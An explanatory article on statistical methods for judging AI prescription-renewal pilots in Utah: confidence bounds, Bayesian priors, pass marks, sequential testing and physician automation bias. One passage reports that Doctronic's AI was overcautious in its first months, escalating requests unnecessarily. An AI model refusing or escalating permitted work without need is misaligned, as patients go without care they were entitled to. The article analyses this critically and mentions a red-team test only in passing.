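C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. When k is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Statisticians call the solution an exact bound because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The bell-curve method fails when k is zero because it produces an interval with no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies without adverse events commonly reported no interval.

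| Harmful decisions found | Upper bound, 250 cases | Upper bound, 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.88% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 3.07% | 0.62% |

One harmful decision in 250 is an observed rate of 0.4 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 1.88 percent, or 1 in 53. To bring the upper bound back to 1.19 percent, the AI would need another 147 cases without harm, for a total of 397. A pilot's pass mark and stopping rules determine whether it should continue in order to collect them.

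In October, KUER published September totals for Doctronic of fewer than 600 completed renewals, including 13 in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. How many of the 13 would have seriously injured someone is not public. If none would have, 600 renewals give a rough upper bound of 0.5 percent on the rate of seriously harmful decisions, or about 500 per 100,000 renewals. If one would have, the bound rises to 0.79 percent, and if all 13 would have, to 3.4 percent. Doctronic's own risk ratings point towards the lower end, but they covered only the first months. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

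Some outcomes occur often enough on their own that researchers should expect cases even if the treatment is safe. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients, as many as in Doctronic's first two phases combined. The researchers chose that number because they could recruit that many patients within two years. They calculated that finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in this population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a second one of 10,000 patients.

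A study of AI renewals would face the same difficulty if it counted injuries instead of harmful decisions. Some people taking lisinopril develop high potassium no matter who prescribes it. Researchers who found ten such cases among 1,250 patients could conclude little about the AI unless they knew how many to expect under ordinary renewal.

### Repeat requests from the same patient

Several requests from the same patient provide overlapping evidence, so they violate the assumption that cases are independent. Doctronic receives many such requests, and co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that they come from older people with several chronic conditions.

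Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with a *design effect*, which converts the number of cases into a smaller effective number:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of requests per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one patient's requests. A patient's second request is as informative as a request from a new patient if ρ is 0, and adds no information if ρ is 1. Suppose 80 patients make 250 requests, or about 3.1 each, and none of the renewals causes harm.

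| Correlation between one patient's requests | Effective cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.19% |
| 0.2 | 175 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 121 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 80 | 3.7% |

With full correlation, the upper bound is three times as high as the simple calculation gives. The correction is approximate because statisticians designed it for averages, not for bounds on rare events. It is also too small if a few patients make a large share of the requests. The October totals count requests and renewals but not patients, so outsiders can't work out the effective number of cases for Doctronic.

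Counting patients instead of requests removes this overlap, but different patients can still share a cause of failure because the same software handles all of them. If the AI never asks about salt substitutes, it will make the same mistake with every lisinopril patient who uses one. If the first 250 patients include two such people, the pilot has tested that weakness only twice, and the other 248 clean cases provide no evidence about it.

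### Starting from earlier evidence

A company could reply that its AI has already passed tests, and perhaps handled thousands of other patients, before the supervised phase begins, so a modest number of live cases might be enough to confirm what the company already knows.

Bayesian statistics makes this argument precise. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the rates of harmful decisions that the AI might have. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, whose density at rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Its average is a/(a + b), and it carries roughly the weight of a + b earlier cases, of which a were harmful. Each new harmful decision adds 1 to a, and each clean case adds 1 to b, so after 250 clean cases Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + 250). The analyst can then calculate an upper limit that the AI's rate has a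 95 percent probability of being below. Unlike the confidence bound, this limit directly describes the probability of the AI's rate, but it depends on the prior.

Winkler and colleagues illustrate the method with a dye for medical imaging. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. They then use a prior in which the new dye's average risk equals the old dye's, with a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.75 percent. This prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which counts only as much as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the Bayesian bound is 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

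They are right to use real knowledge in the prior. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, gives even odds that a new dye seriously harms most of the people who receive it, which nobody believes. But the dye example also shows that a prior can contain strong assumptions that are easy to miss. A Beta distribution whose first parameter, a, is far below 1 puts most of its probability next to zero. Beta(0.042, 27.96) implies about a 66 percent chance that the new dye harms fewer than one patient in a million, before anyone has received it. Someone who thinks only that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one is unlikely to believe that.

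Different priors have a similar effect on 250 clean AI renewals:

| Prior | What it assumes before the first supervised case | Bayesian 95% bound after 250 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 1.19% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Another standard "uninformative" prior | 0.76% |
| Beta(1, 999) | About 1 in 1,000, with the weight of 1,000 cases | 0.24% |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | About 1 in 1,000, with the weight of 100 cases | 0.17% |

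The first two rows use conventional priors meant to assume nothing about the rate, yet one bound is over a third lower than the other. The priors in the last two rows both put the average rate at 1 in 1,000, but the one with a tenth of the other's weight gives the lower bound, again because its small a concentrates the probability near zero. Winkler and colleagues stress how sensitive the result is to a when no harmful events have occurred. With Beta(0.1, 99.9), the bound is 0.58 percent before the AI has seen any patients, about the same bound that the rule of three gives after 500 clean cases. A regulator who receives a Bayesian calculation should therefore ask for the bound at zero supervised cases. If that bound is already low enough to justify autonomous operation, the prior alone is enough to justify it, without any evidence from the pilot.

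In its proposal to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic reported that no clinical hallucinations occurred in its study of 500 urgent-care encounters. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of encounters, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent, according to the company. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

If all 500 encounters counted as clean renewals, a flat prior would become Beta(1, 501), and 250 clean live cases would lower the upper bound on the harm rate to 0.40 percent. If each encounter counted as a tenth of a live renewal, the bound would be 0.99 percent. The treatment plans differed from the clinician's in four encounters. If all four counted as harmful decisions, the bound would be 1.21 percent, no better than the 250 live cases would give alone. The study's headline figures don't show which way of counting is right, because they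 measure agreement with a clinician, who may make the same mistake as the system or differ from it harmlessly.

Earlier cases can fairly substitute for supervised ones if the same version of the AI did the same task for similar patients, and if someone checked its decisions for the same kind of harm. The urgent-care study involved a different task and measured agreement rather than harm, so it deserves little weight. A regulator should decide how much to discount earlier evidence before the live results come in. Otherwise the company can look for a discount that lets it meet the requirement.

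Without prior evidence, ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 harm-free cases. A company that wants to rule it out with 250 is treating its earlier evidence as equal to about 2,745 harm-free live renewals. That would be hard to defend if the earlier evidence were 500 urgent-care visits. It would be much easier to defend in a second state that adopted the same software and drug list after several thousand well-checked renewals in Utah. Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona, according to Fierce Healthcare.

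Software updates raise the same issue within a single pilot. If Doctronic changes the AI after the 200th supervised case, the first 200 cases are evidence about an earlier version. The new version would reach the threshold of 250 with only 50 supervised cases of its own. Even if none of those 50 involved harm, they alone would rule out only harm rates above 5.8 percent.

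## Pass marks and the rules for stopping or extending supervision

Legion Health and Nolla Health must complete a set number of cases and reach a pass mark before they can leave prior review. This makes the supervised phase a test, which an AI could pass even though physicians disagree with it too often, or fail even though it is good enough. The chance of each error depends on the number of cases, the pass mark and the AI's *true disagreement rate*, the share of its decisions that physicians would object to if they could review an unlimited number.

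### The chance of passing at each error rate

Factories face a similar problem when they must accept or refuse a delivery after inspecting only part of it, and they usually use *acceptance sampling*. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a version in which an inspector examines n items and accepts the delivery if at most c are defective. In a supervised phase, n is the number of cases and c is the largest number of disagreements allowed for a pass.

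For Legion's first test, which requires more than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests, c is 4. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum over i = 0 to 4 of C(250, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(250 − i)

If the true disagreement rate is 1 percent, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent, which add up to 89 percent. Repeating this sum for every possible rate gives the test's *operating characteristic*, a curve that starts near 100 percent for an excellent system and falls towards zero as the system gets worse.

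The table gives points on three such curves. The third is for Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne creams. Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement to advance, according to a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). This allows up to 5 disagreements among its first 100 patients if each receives one prescription.

| True disagreement rate | Legion, first test: at most 4 in 250 | Legion, second test: at most 9 in 1,000 | Nolla, first test: at most 5 in 100 |
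|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 98% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 4% | 3% | under 0.1% | 79% |
| 5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 62% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Designers of acceptance tests normally work in the opposite direction. They first choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then decide how often the test may give the wrong result for each, as *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains. The chance of failing an acceptable product is the *producer's risk*, and the chance of passing an unacceptable one is the *consumer's risk*. Suppose a regulator considers 1 percent disagreement acceptable and 3 percent unacceptable. Legion's first test then has a producer's risk of 11 percent and a consumer's risk of 13 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, passing and failing are about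 equally likely.

The second test is much harder to pass. An AI with a true rate of 1 percent has only a 41 percent chance of passing both tests. It would need a true rate of about 0.6 percent to have a 90 percent chance.

It is unclear whether a physician could do that well. The State of Utah told the licensing board that reviewers agree with each other only as often as they agree with Doctronic's AI. If so, physicians disagree over roughly 9 percent of renewals, and a physician doing the AI's job would have about one chance in a million of passing Legion's first test. Legion handles a narrower set of drugs, so its reviewers may disagree less. But the state can't know whether the 98 percent standard is demanding or impossible until it measures how often two physicians agree on the same psychiatric renewals.

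Nolla's first test is lenient by comparison. The company reports more than 96 percent agreement with doctors in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true disagreement rate is 4 percent, Nolla would pass 79 percent of the time. However, two physicians review each of its early prescriptions, and the result depends on how the state combines their opinions. If each physician objects to 4 percent of prescriptions and a single objection counts as a disagreement, the combined rate is between 4 and 8 percent, depending on how much their objections overlap. At 8 percent, Nolla would pass only 18 percent of the time.

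### How many hard stops the AI has faced

Nolla must also catch every hard stop, meaning a condition that rules a patient out. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* gives pregnancy and a weakened immune system as examples. The rule targets the errors most likely to injure someone, but a perfect record is weak evidence if few patients had a hard stop.

If 5 of the 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches all five, the sample size for estimating its miss rate is 5. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent.

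| Patients with a hard stop, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Total patients needed if 1 in 20 has a hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20 |
| 5 | 45% | 100 |
| 10 | 26% | 200 |
| 20 | 14% | 400 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,180 |
| 299 | 1% | 5,980 |

An AI that misses one hard stop in five would still have a 33 percent chance of catching five out of five. If no patient in the first 100 has a hard stop, the AI passes automatically. Each type of hard stop also needs its own count. If four of the five patients are pregnant and one has a weakened immune system, catching that one case is almost no evidence that the AI will recognise the next patient with a weakened immune system.

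A regulator could require a minimum number of hard-stop cases of each kind and extend prior review until that number is reached. For rare conditions this could take years, so the developer could add simulated patients. For example, testers could run 299 scripted conversations in which the patient mentions a pregnancy, some plainly and some only in passing. These tests would show whether the software recognises what patients tell it, but not how often real patients forget to mention a pregnancy, don't know about it or prefer not to disclose it.

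An outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, tested Doctronic and reported to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The team found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, and the office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. But people trying to trick the software behave differently from patients who forget a diagnosis, so the red team's report can't supply the missing hard-stop cases.

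### Trivial and dangerous disagreements

Legion's hard stops include suicidality, but the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the terms includes no separate limit on how many hard stops the AI may miss. If the agreement rate is the only test, an AI that renewed antidepressants for four suicidal patients without alerting anyone could pass with 98.4 percent, while an AI whose reviewers objected five times to a 90-day supply because they preferred 30 days would fail.

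In a June letter to Utah's licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that Doctronic's tool is safe for independent use. It asked for evaluations that also check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems and whether it wrongly approves or denies refills.

Doctronic grades disagreements by risk, which could separate trivial ones from dangerous ones, but the right grade may depend on information nobody has yet. Fierce Healthcare reported that when the first reviewers did not approve a renewal, they asked for more information. For the man whose salt substitute has raised his potassium to 6.2, a missing blood test looks like a minor gap until the result shows that the renewal was a harmful decision. Grades would be more informative if reviewers assigned them after the missing result came in.

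A regulator could combine the grades into a weighted score. It might give 1 point to a minor disagreement, 5 to a moderate one and 25 to a harmful decision, and fail any AI with more than 10 points in 250 cases. The score counts every disagreement, but someone has to decide that one harmful decision counts as much as 25 minor disagreements. With a higher limit, an AI could also make a harmful decision and still pass because it did well on trivial matters.

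Separate limits avoid that trade. Suppose physicians disagree with 1 percent of an AI's decisions and a fifth of those decisions are harmful. The AI would have an 89 percent chance of passing Legion's first test. If the regulator also allowed no harmful decisions, the chance would fall to 57 percent. That is an improvement, but the AI would still pass more often than not, even though it makes a harmful decision in one case out of 500.

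Escalations also need their own limit. An AI as overcautious as Doctronic's was in its first five months would produce about 22 disagreements in 250 requests through unnecessary escalations alone. If Legion's test counts these disagreements, such an AI would fail even if it never proposed an unsafe renewal, and the company's easiest way to pass would be to make the AI escalate less. If the test counts only recommended renewals, the company could have the AI escalate every doubtful case and reach the 98 percent pass mark on the easy ones. Setting one limit on unsafe renewals and another, looser one on unnecessary escalations would remove both incentives.

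### Trying again after a failure

The curves above assume that the developer takes each test once. If a developer that fails can discard the results and start again with 250 new cases, its chance of eventually passing rises with every attempt.

| True disagreement rate | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| 3% | 13% | 24% | 34% | 50% |

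An AI that the regulator considers unacceptable at 3 percent would thus have an even chance of release within 1,250 cases, without any improvement.

Keeping the old cases in the total reduces the problem. If the company adds 250 cases after a failure and needs more than 98 percent agreement over all 500, the chance of passing rises only from 13 to 15 percent for a system with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent. It rises more, from 44 to 57 percent, for a borderline system with a true disagreement rate of 2 percent. But if the company can check the running agreement rate after every case and stop as soon as it exceeds 98 percent, a system with a true disagreement rate of exactly 2 percent is certain to pass eventually, because chance will at some point carry its running rate above 98 percent.

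Many companies would change the AI after a failure, as they should, and the new version would then need a new count of supervised cases. But a useless change also gives the company another attempt, and a pass on that attempt doesn't show whether the company fixed the AI or got lucky.

A regulator can allow for this by making the second test stricter. If the first test allows 4 disagreements in 250 cases and the second allows 2, a system whose disagreement rate stays at 3 percent has a 1.9 percent chance of passing the second test, which raises its overall chance of passing by less than two percentage points. A system that has improved to 1 percent would have only a 54 percent chance of passing the stricter test, so the company might prefer a larger sample.

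Doctronic's AI may change even without a failure, because the company's agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

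The drug list can change as well, and the state has already removed drugs from Doctronic's. If a regulator removes the drugs that caused the most disagreements and deletes their cases from the record, the agreement rate rises even though the AI is no better with the remaining drugs. Some of the deleted disagreements will also have been due to chance, so the new rate will probably overstate how well the AI does with the remaining drugs. Confirming the rate requires new cases involving those drugs.

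### Wald's sequential test

Companies and regulators have good reasons to look at results early. Under Legion's rule, the fifth disagreement decides the outcome. If the true disagreement rate were 9 percent, the fifth would come at about case 56 on average, and the remaining 194 cases could not change the result.

The *sequential probability ratio test* lets them look after every case without losing control of the error risks. *Sequential Acceptance Testing* credits its limits to work by the statisticians Abraham Wald and G. A. Barnard in 1945 and 1946. The test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under an unacceptable error rate to how probable they are under an acceptable one. For prescription renewals, it could work as follows:

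1. The regulator chooses 1 percent disagreement as acceptable and 3 percent as unacceptable.
2. The regulator accepts a 10 percent chance of failing an AI at 1 percent (the producer's risk, α) and a 5 percent chance of releasing one at 3 percent (the consumer's risk, β).
3. These choices fix two limits. The lower one is β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.90, or 0.056. The upper one is (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.
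4. The ratio starts at 1. Each agreement multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3.
5. The AI passes when the ratio falls to 0.056 and fails when it reaches 9.5. Until then, prior review continues.

Suppose physicians agree with the first 60 renewals, which lowers the ratio to 0.29. At case 61, the AI proposes renewing lisinopril without a recent blood test and the physician objects, so the ratio triples to 0.88, close to its starting value. If physicians agree with every renewal after that, the ratio reaches the lower limit at case 197 and the AI passes.

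| Disagreements so far | AI passes at case | AI fails if the latest disagreement comes by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142 | — |
| 1 | 197 | — |
| 2 | 252 | — |
| 3 | 307 | 54 |
| 4 | 361 | 109 |
| 5 | 416 | 163 |

Each disagreement delays release by about 55 cases, so a company always knows how much supervision its latest error has added. By Wald's approximations, the test would need about 258 cases on average to reach a decision on an AI with a 1 percent disagreement rate, and about 152 on one with a 3 percent rate. RAC's introductory sheet for reliability engineers calls this the average sample number. A test of fixed size with the same two risks would need 436 cases and allow 7 disagreements.

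An unlucky run can last much longer than the average, so the regulator should also set a maximum number of cases and decide in advance what happens when the AI reaches it. Continuing prior review is the safer default. A maximum changes the error risks slightly, so the designers need to include it when they calculate those risks.

Wald's test saves far less time when it is used to check for rare harm. If the acceptable rate of harmful decisions is 1 in 10,000 and the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the same limits require 3,210 cases without a harmful decision before release. One harmful decision after a long run without any would add about 2,560 cases. The test is therefore better suited to the part of a pilot that measures ordinary disagreement.

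### Planned looks and a stopping rule fixed in advance

Utah's regulators receive monthly reports, so a decision after every case may be impractical. *Group-sequential limits*, which are common in clinical trials, instead allow a few planned analyses, each strict enough to keep the combined risk of error within a chosen total.

For renewals, a plan with two checkpoints might end prior review after 250 cases if there have been at most 2 disagreements. Otherwise, prior review continues to 500 cases, and the AI passes if there have been at most 8 disagreements in total. The test ends as soon as a ninth disagreement occurs.

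| True disagreement rate | Legion's first test | Legion's 98 percent mark, checked at 250 and again at 500 | Two-look plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 57% | 35% |
| 3% | 13% | 15% | 5% |

A good system is also more likely to pass under the two-look plan. An AI at 1 percent passes 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent under Legion's single test. Just over half of such systems finish after 250 cases, but the rest need up to 500.

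These guarantees hold only if the company and the state set the rule before seeing any results. They would have to agree on the planned looks and the limit at each one, the maximum number of cases, how to combine the opinions of two reviewers, which software changes restart the count, and what counts as a disagreement. If a request for a blood test counts as a disagreement in January, it must still count in June, after the company has seen how many such requests there are.

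A regulator can add emergency stops at any time without raising the consumer's risk (the chance that a bad system passes), because they only add ways to fail. One sensible stop would pause the pilot after any harmful decision until someone has investigated it. To apply this rule, the state needs prompt reports of harm. Cybernews reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours. Doctronic's contract relies on monthly reports, and at the AI's average pace through September, it would complete about 65 more renewals between reports.

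The Doctronic contract allows the office's director to amend the testing plan in writing, even after results have come in. A change may be justified, for example if reviewers find a danger nobody foresaw. But if the office relaxes a limit or adds another look after a failure, it should publish the results it had seen before the change, so that outsiders can recalculate the chance that a bad system would have passed.

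## How well physician review detects the AI's errors

A limit on disagreements or harmful decisions works only if physicians notice them. A reviewing physician can miss a problem that exists or report one that doesn't. How strongly a clean record supports the AI's safety therefore depends on reviewer sensitivity, which is the share of the AI's harmful decisions that the physician recognises.

### What missed errors do to the upper bound

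If the AI makes harmful decisions at rate p and reviewers recognise a share s of them, harmful decisions appear in the record at rate p × s. A clean record limits only that product:

(1 − p × s)^n = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(n × s)

| Reviewer sensitivity | Upper bound after 250 cases with no harmful decision found | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
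| 100% | 1.2% | 2,995 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 3,328 |
| 70% | 1.7% | 4,279 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 5,990 |
| 30% | 4.0% | 9,985 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 29,956 |

If reviewers catch 50 percent of the AI's errors, 250 supervised cases provide about as much evidence as 125 cases with perfect review. Utah's published results don't include an estimate of reviewer sensitivity, so we can't tell which row applies to Doctronic.

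A single percentage also hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 percent of the mistakes that are visible in the AI's conversation with the patient and none of those that depend on a blood test nobody has seen. If the two kinds are equally common, average sensitivity is 45 percent. Adding cases would tighten the bound on the visible mistakes but would never give one for the others.

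### Seeing the AI's answer first

Under the contract, Doctronic's reviewers check decisions the AI has already made. People tend to accept a computer's advice without verifying it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Several recent experiments have measured it in physicians.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult the model's suggestions. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, and that the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because these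 physicians were trained and free to ignore the advice, a short course for reviewers is unlikely to eliminate this effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's, whereas the trial compared two groups of physicians. 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. On average, seeing the AI's answers raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

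A reviewer, though, has to catch the AI when it is wrong. The published counts imply that this happened in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (92 decisions): physician has the right answer | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| AI right (644 decisions): physician has a wrong answer | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |

If physicians are counted as catching an error only when they answer correctly, their sensitivity fell from 52 to 34 percent once they saw the AI's answer. At 34 percent sensitivity, the upper bound on the AI's error rate after 250 clean cases would be about 3.5 percent. This measure is strict, because a physician who gave a different wrong answer would still have disagreed with the AI. The results also come from dermatology exam questions, which are very different from prescription renewals.

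The physicians were most easily misled when the AI's sources looked convincing. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and the numbers are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Other researchers have found that explanations can mislead too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

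Some published rates of automation bias look much lower, partly because they are calculated over all readings, including those where the AI was right. For a supervised phase, the relevant figure is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that get past the reviewer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. They did worse by adopting wrong AI advice in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the pathologists did worse in 10 percent of the readings where its advice was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent,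 but the 560 also include assessments in which the AI was right.

### Long runs of approvals

Each physician in these experiments with language models judged only 6 or 16 cases, and wrong answers were common. A reviewer in a renewal pilot may read hundreds of cases with almost no dangerous errors. If the AI makes a harmful decision once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 55 percent chance that 600 renewals contain none. A physician could review Doctronic's first nine months of renewals without seeing a harmful decision, and could reasonably conclude that careful reading seldom changes anything.

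*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained overreliance as a problem of attention. People were especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. In the *Stuck on Suggestions* experiment, by contrast, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

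At Doctronic's average of about 67 completed renewals a month, physician workload is probably not a serious problem yet. At 2,000 a month and five minutes each, reviewing would take 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job. A pilot could monitor this by recording how long each review takes. The agreement rate counts a 20-second approval the same as a ten-minute one, although the two are unlikely to be equally reliable.

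### Reviewers who work for the company

The contract requires reviewers to hold a Utah licence but does not require them to be independent of Doctronic. The monthly reports to the Utah Office of AI Policy must include observations from the company's "in-house licensed physicians", and the results published in May came from Doctronic's own reviewers.

No published evidence shows that these physicians were lenient, and they declined to approve 9 percent of the recommended renewals at first reading. But their employer benefits each time they agree with the AI, and doubtful cases require judgment, such as whether to ask for a blood test or accept the patient's assurance. If company physicians resolve such doubts in the AI's favour even slightly more often than outside physicians would, reviewer sensitivity falls without anyone acting in bad faith. Only a comparison with outside physicians reading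 the same cases could show whether this happens.

### What neither the AI nor the reviewer can see

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* says the physicians judged renewals "based on the AI’s gathered information". If that information was wrong or incomplete, they could make the wrong decision for the patient even if they assessed the file correctly.

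The Utah Office of AI Policy's May memorandum gives examples of information a patient's file might lack. A patient on a common type of antidepressant may recently have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can change whether the drug is suitable. A hospital may have stopped a drug at discharge while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI recommends renewal, the physician agrees, and the case is counted as a success in the pilot.

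Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this objection in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they noted that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic points out that two drugs on the list, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, need blood tests for safe use.

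The state had already considered the issue in the May memorandum. It pointed out that ordinary renewals often lack a full record too. It was also concerned about access to care, citing an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth visit, but patients could decline both if they gave a reason.

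The state's argument is about whether AI renewals are acceptable compared with ordinary ones. Jaiswal and colleagues' point also applies to measuring harm, where that comparison doesn't help. Even if ordinary renewals are also made without laboratory results, a reviewer who, like the AI, doesn't see those results cannot find out how often their absence leads to harm. The state could accept that risk, but it could not estimate the size of the risk from a high agreement rate.

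The office proposed a stricter rule for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic would need current laboratory values on file before renewing them, so the AI and the reviewer could judge real results. The memorandum proposes no such rule for lisinopril, so the man with the salt substitute could still have his prescription renewed because of a mistaken answer about his last blood test.

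Harm that develops after the review may not be the AI's error, but it could be a sign that the interval between checks is too long. A short supervised phase leaves little time to observe such harm. At 67 renewals a month, if every renewal were for 90 days, about 200 of the first 250 patients would still be taking their tablets when the AI reached the threshold.

### When two physicians disagree

Physicians disagree about renewals for ordinary reasons. One accepts a 14-month-old kidney test while another wants a new one, or one trusts a patient's account of their blood pressure while another asks for readings. Some disagreement with the AI is therefore inevitable. A second opinion can help separate a real error from a difference in judgment, but the result depends on how the pilot combines the two opinions.

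Doctronic's 97 percent figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. Fierce Healthcare attributed the gap from 91 percent to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That is probably true of many of these cases, but the same rule also erases correct objections. Suppose each physician recognises 70 percent of harmful decisions, wrongly objects to 8 percent of sound renewals, and judges independently of the other:

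| The pilot records a disagreement if | Harmful decisions recorded | Sound renewals wrongly recorded | Upper bound after 250 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 70% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Both of two reviewers object | 49% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| At least one of two reviewers objects | 91% | 15% | 1.3% |

The second row shows the results when a case counts as agreed if either physician approves. Under this rule, review by two physicians is less sensitive than review by one. Real physicians' judgments overlap because they share some habits and blind spots, so the true figures would be closer to those in the first row.

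The rule is a reasonable way to estimate how many objections were idiosyncratic, but a poor basis for deciding whether the AI can work without supervision, because a request for more information may be the only sign of a dangerous gap. If first reviewers objected to 9 percent of the nearly 600 renewals completed by September, they raised about 54 objections. Regulators should review all of them, not only the 13 in which the second physician also objected.

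The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that two physicians must approve every acne prescription in the first stage of Nolla's agreement, so a single objection keeps the patient from getting the prescription. This rule corresponds to the third row, which catches the most errors but raises more false alarms. Acne treatment can usually wait a few days while someone resolves a false alarm. The same delay could harm a patient who is about to run out of heart medication, so a renewal pilot using this rule would need a quick way to settle disputes.

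### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care encounters

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), Doctronic's urgent-care study, compared the AI's notes with those of the clinicians who saw the same patients. The match rates were 81 percent for diagnoses (405 of 500 encounters) and 99.2 percent for treatment plans.

The two opinions were not independent, because the clinician received the notes from the AI's interview with each patient before the video visit. Clinicians could ignore the notes, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that many would not have done so entirely. Some of the agreement may therefore be due to the AI's influence on the clinician.

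A language model, GPT-4, also scored the agreement by judging whether the two treatment plans were compatible, allowing for minor differences. It rated the overall clinical similarity of the notes at only 6.1 out of 10 on average, so the pairs it judged compatible included some that differed a good deal. In one pair with a similarity score of 3, the AI listed a broad range of possible diagnoses not linked to the key symptoms, while the clinician gave a single diagnosis and a more definite treatment.

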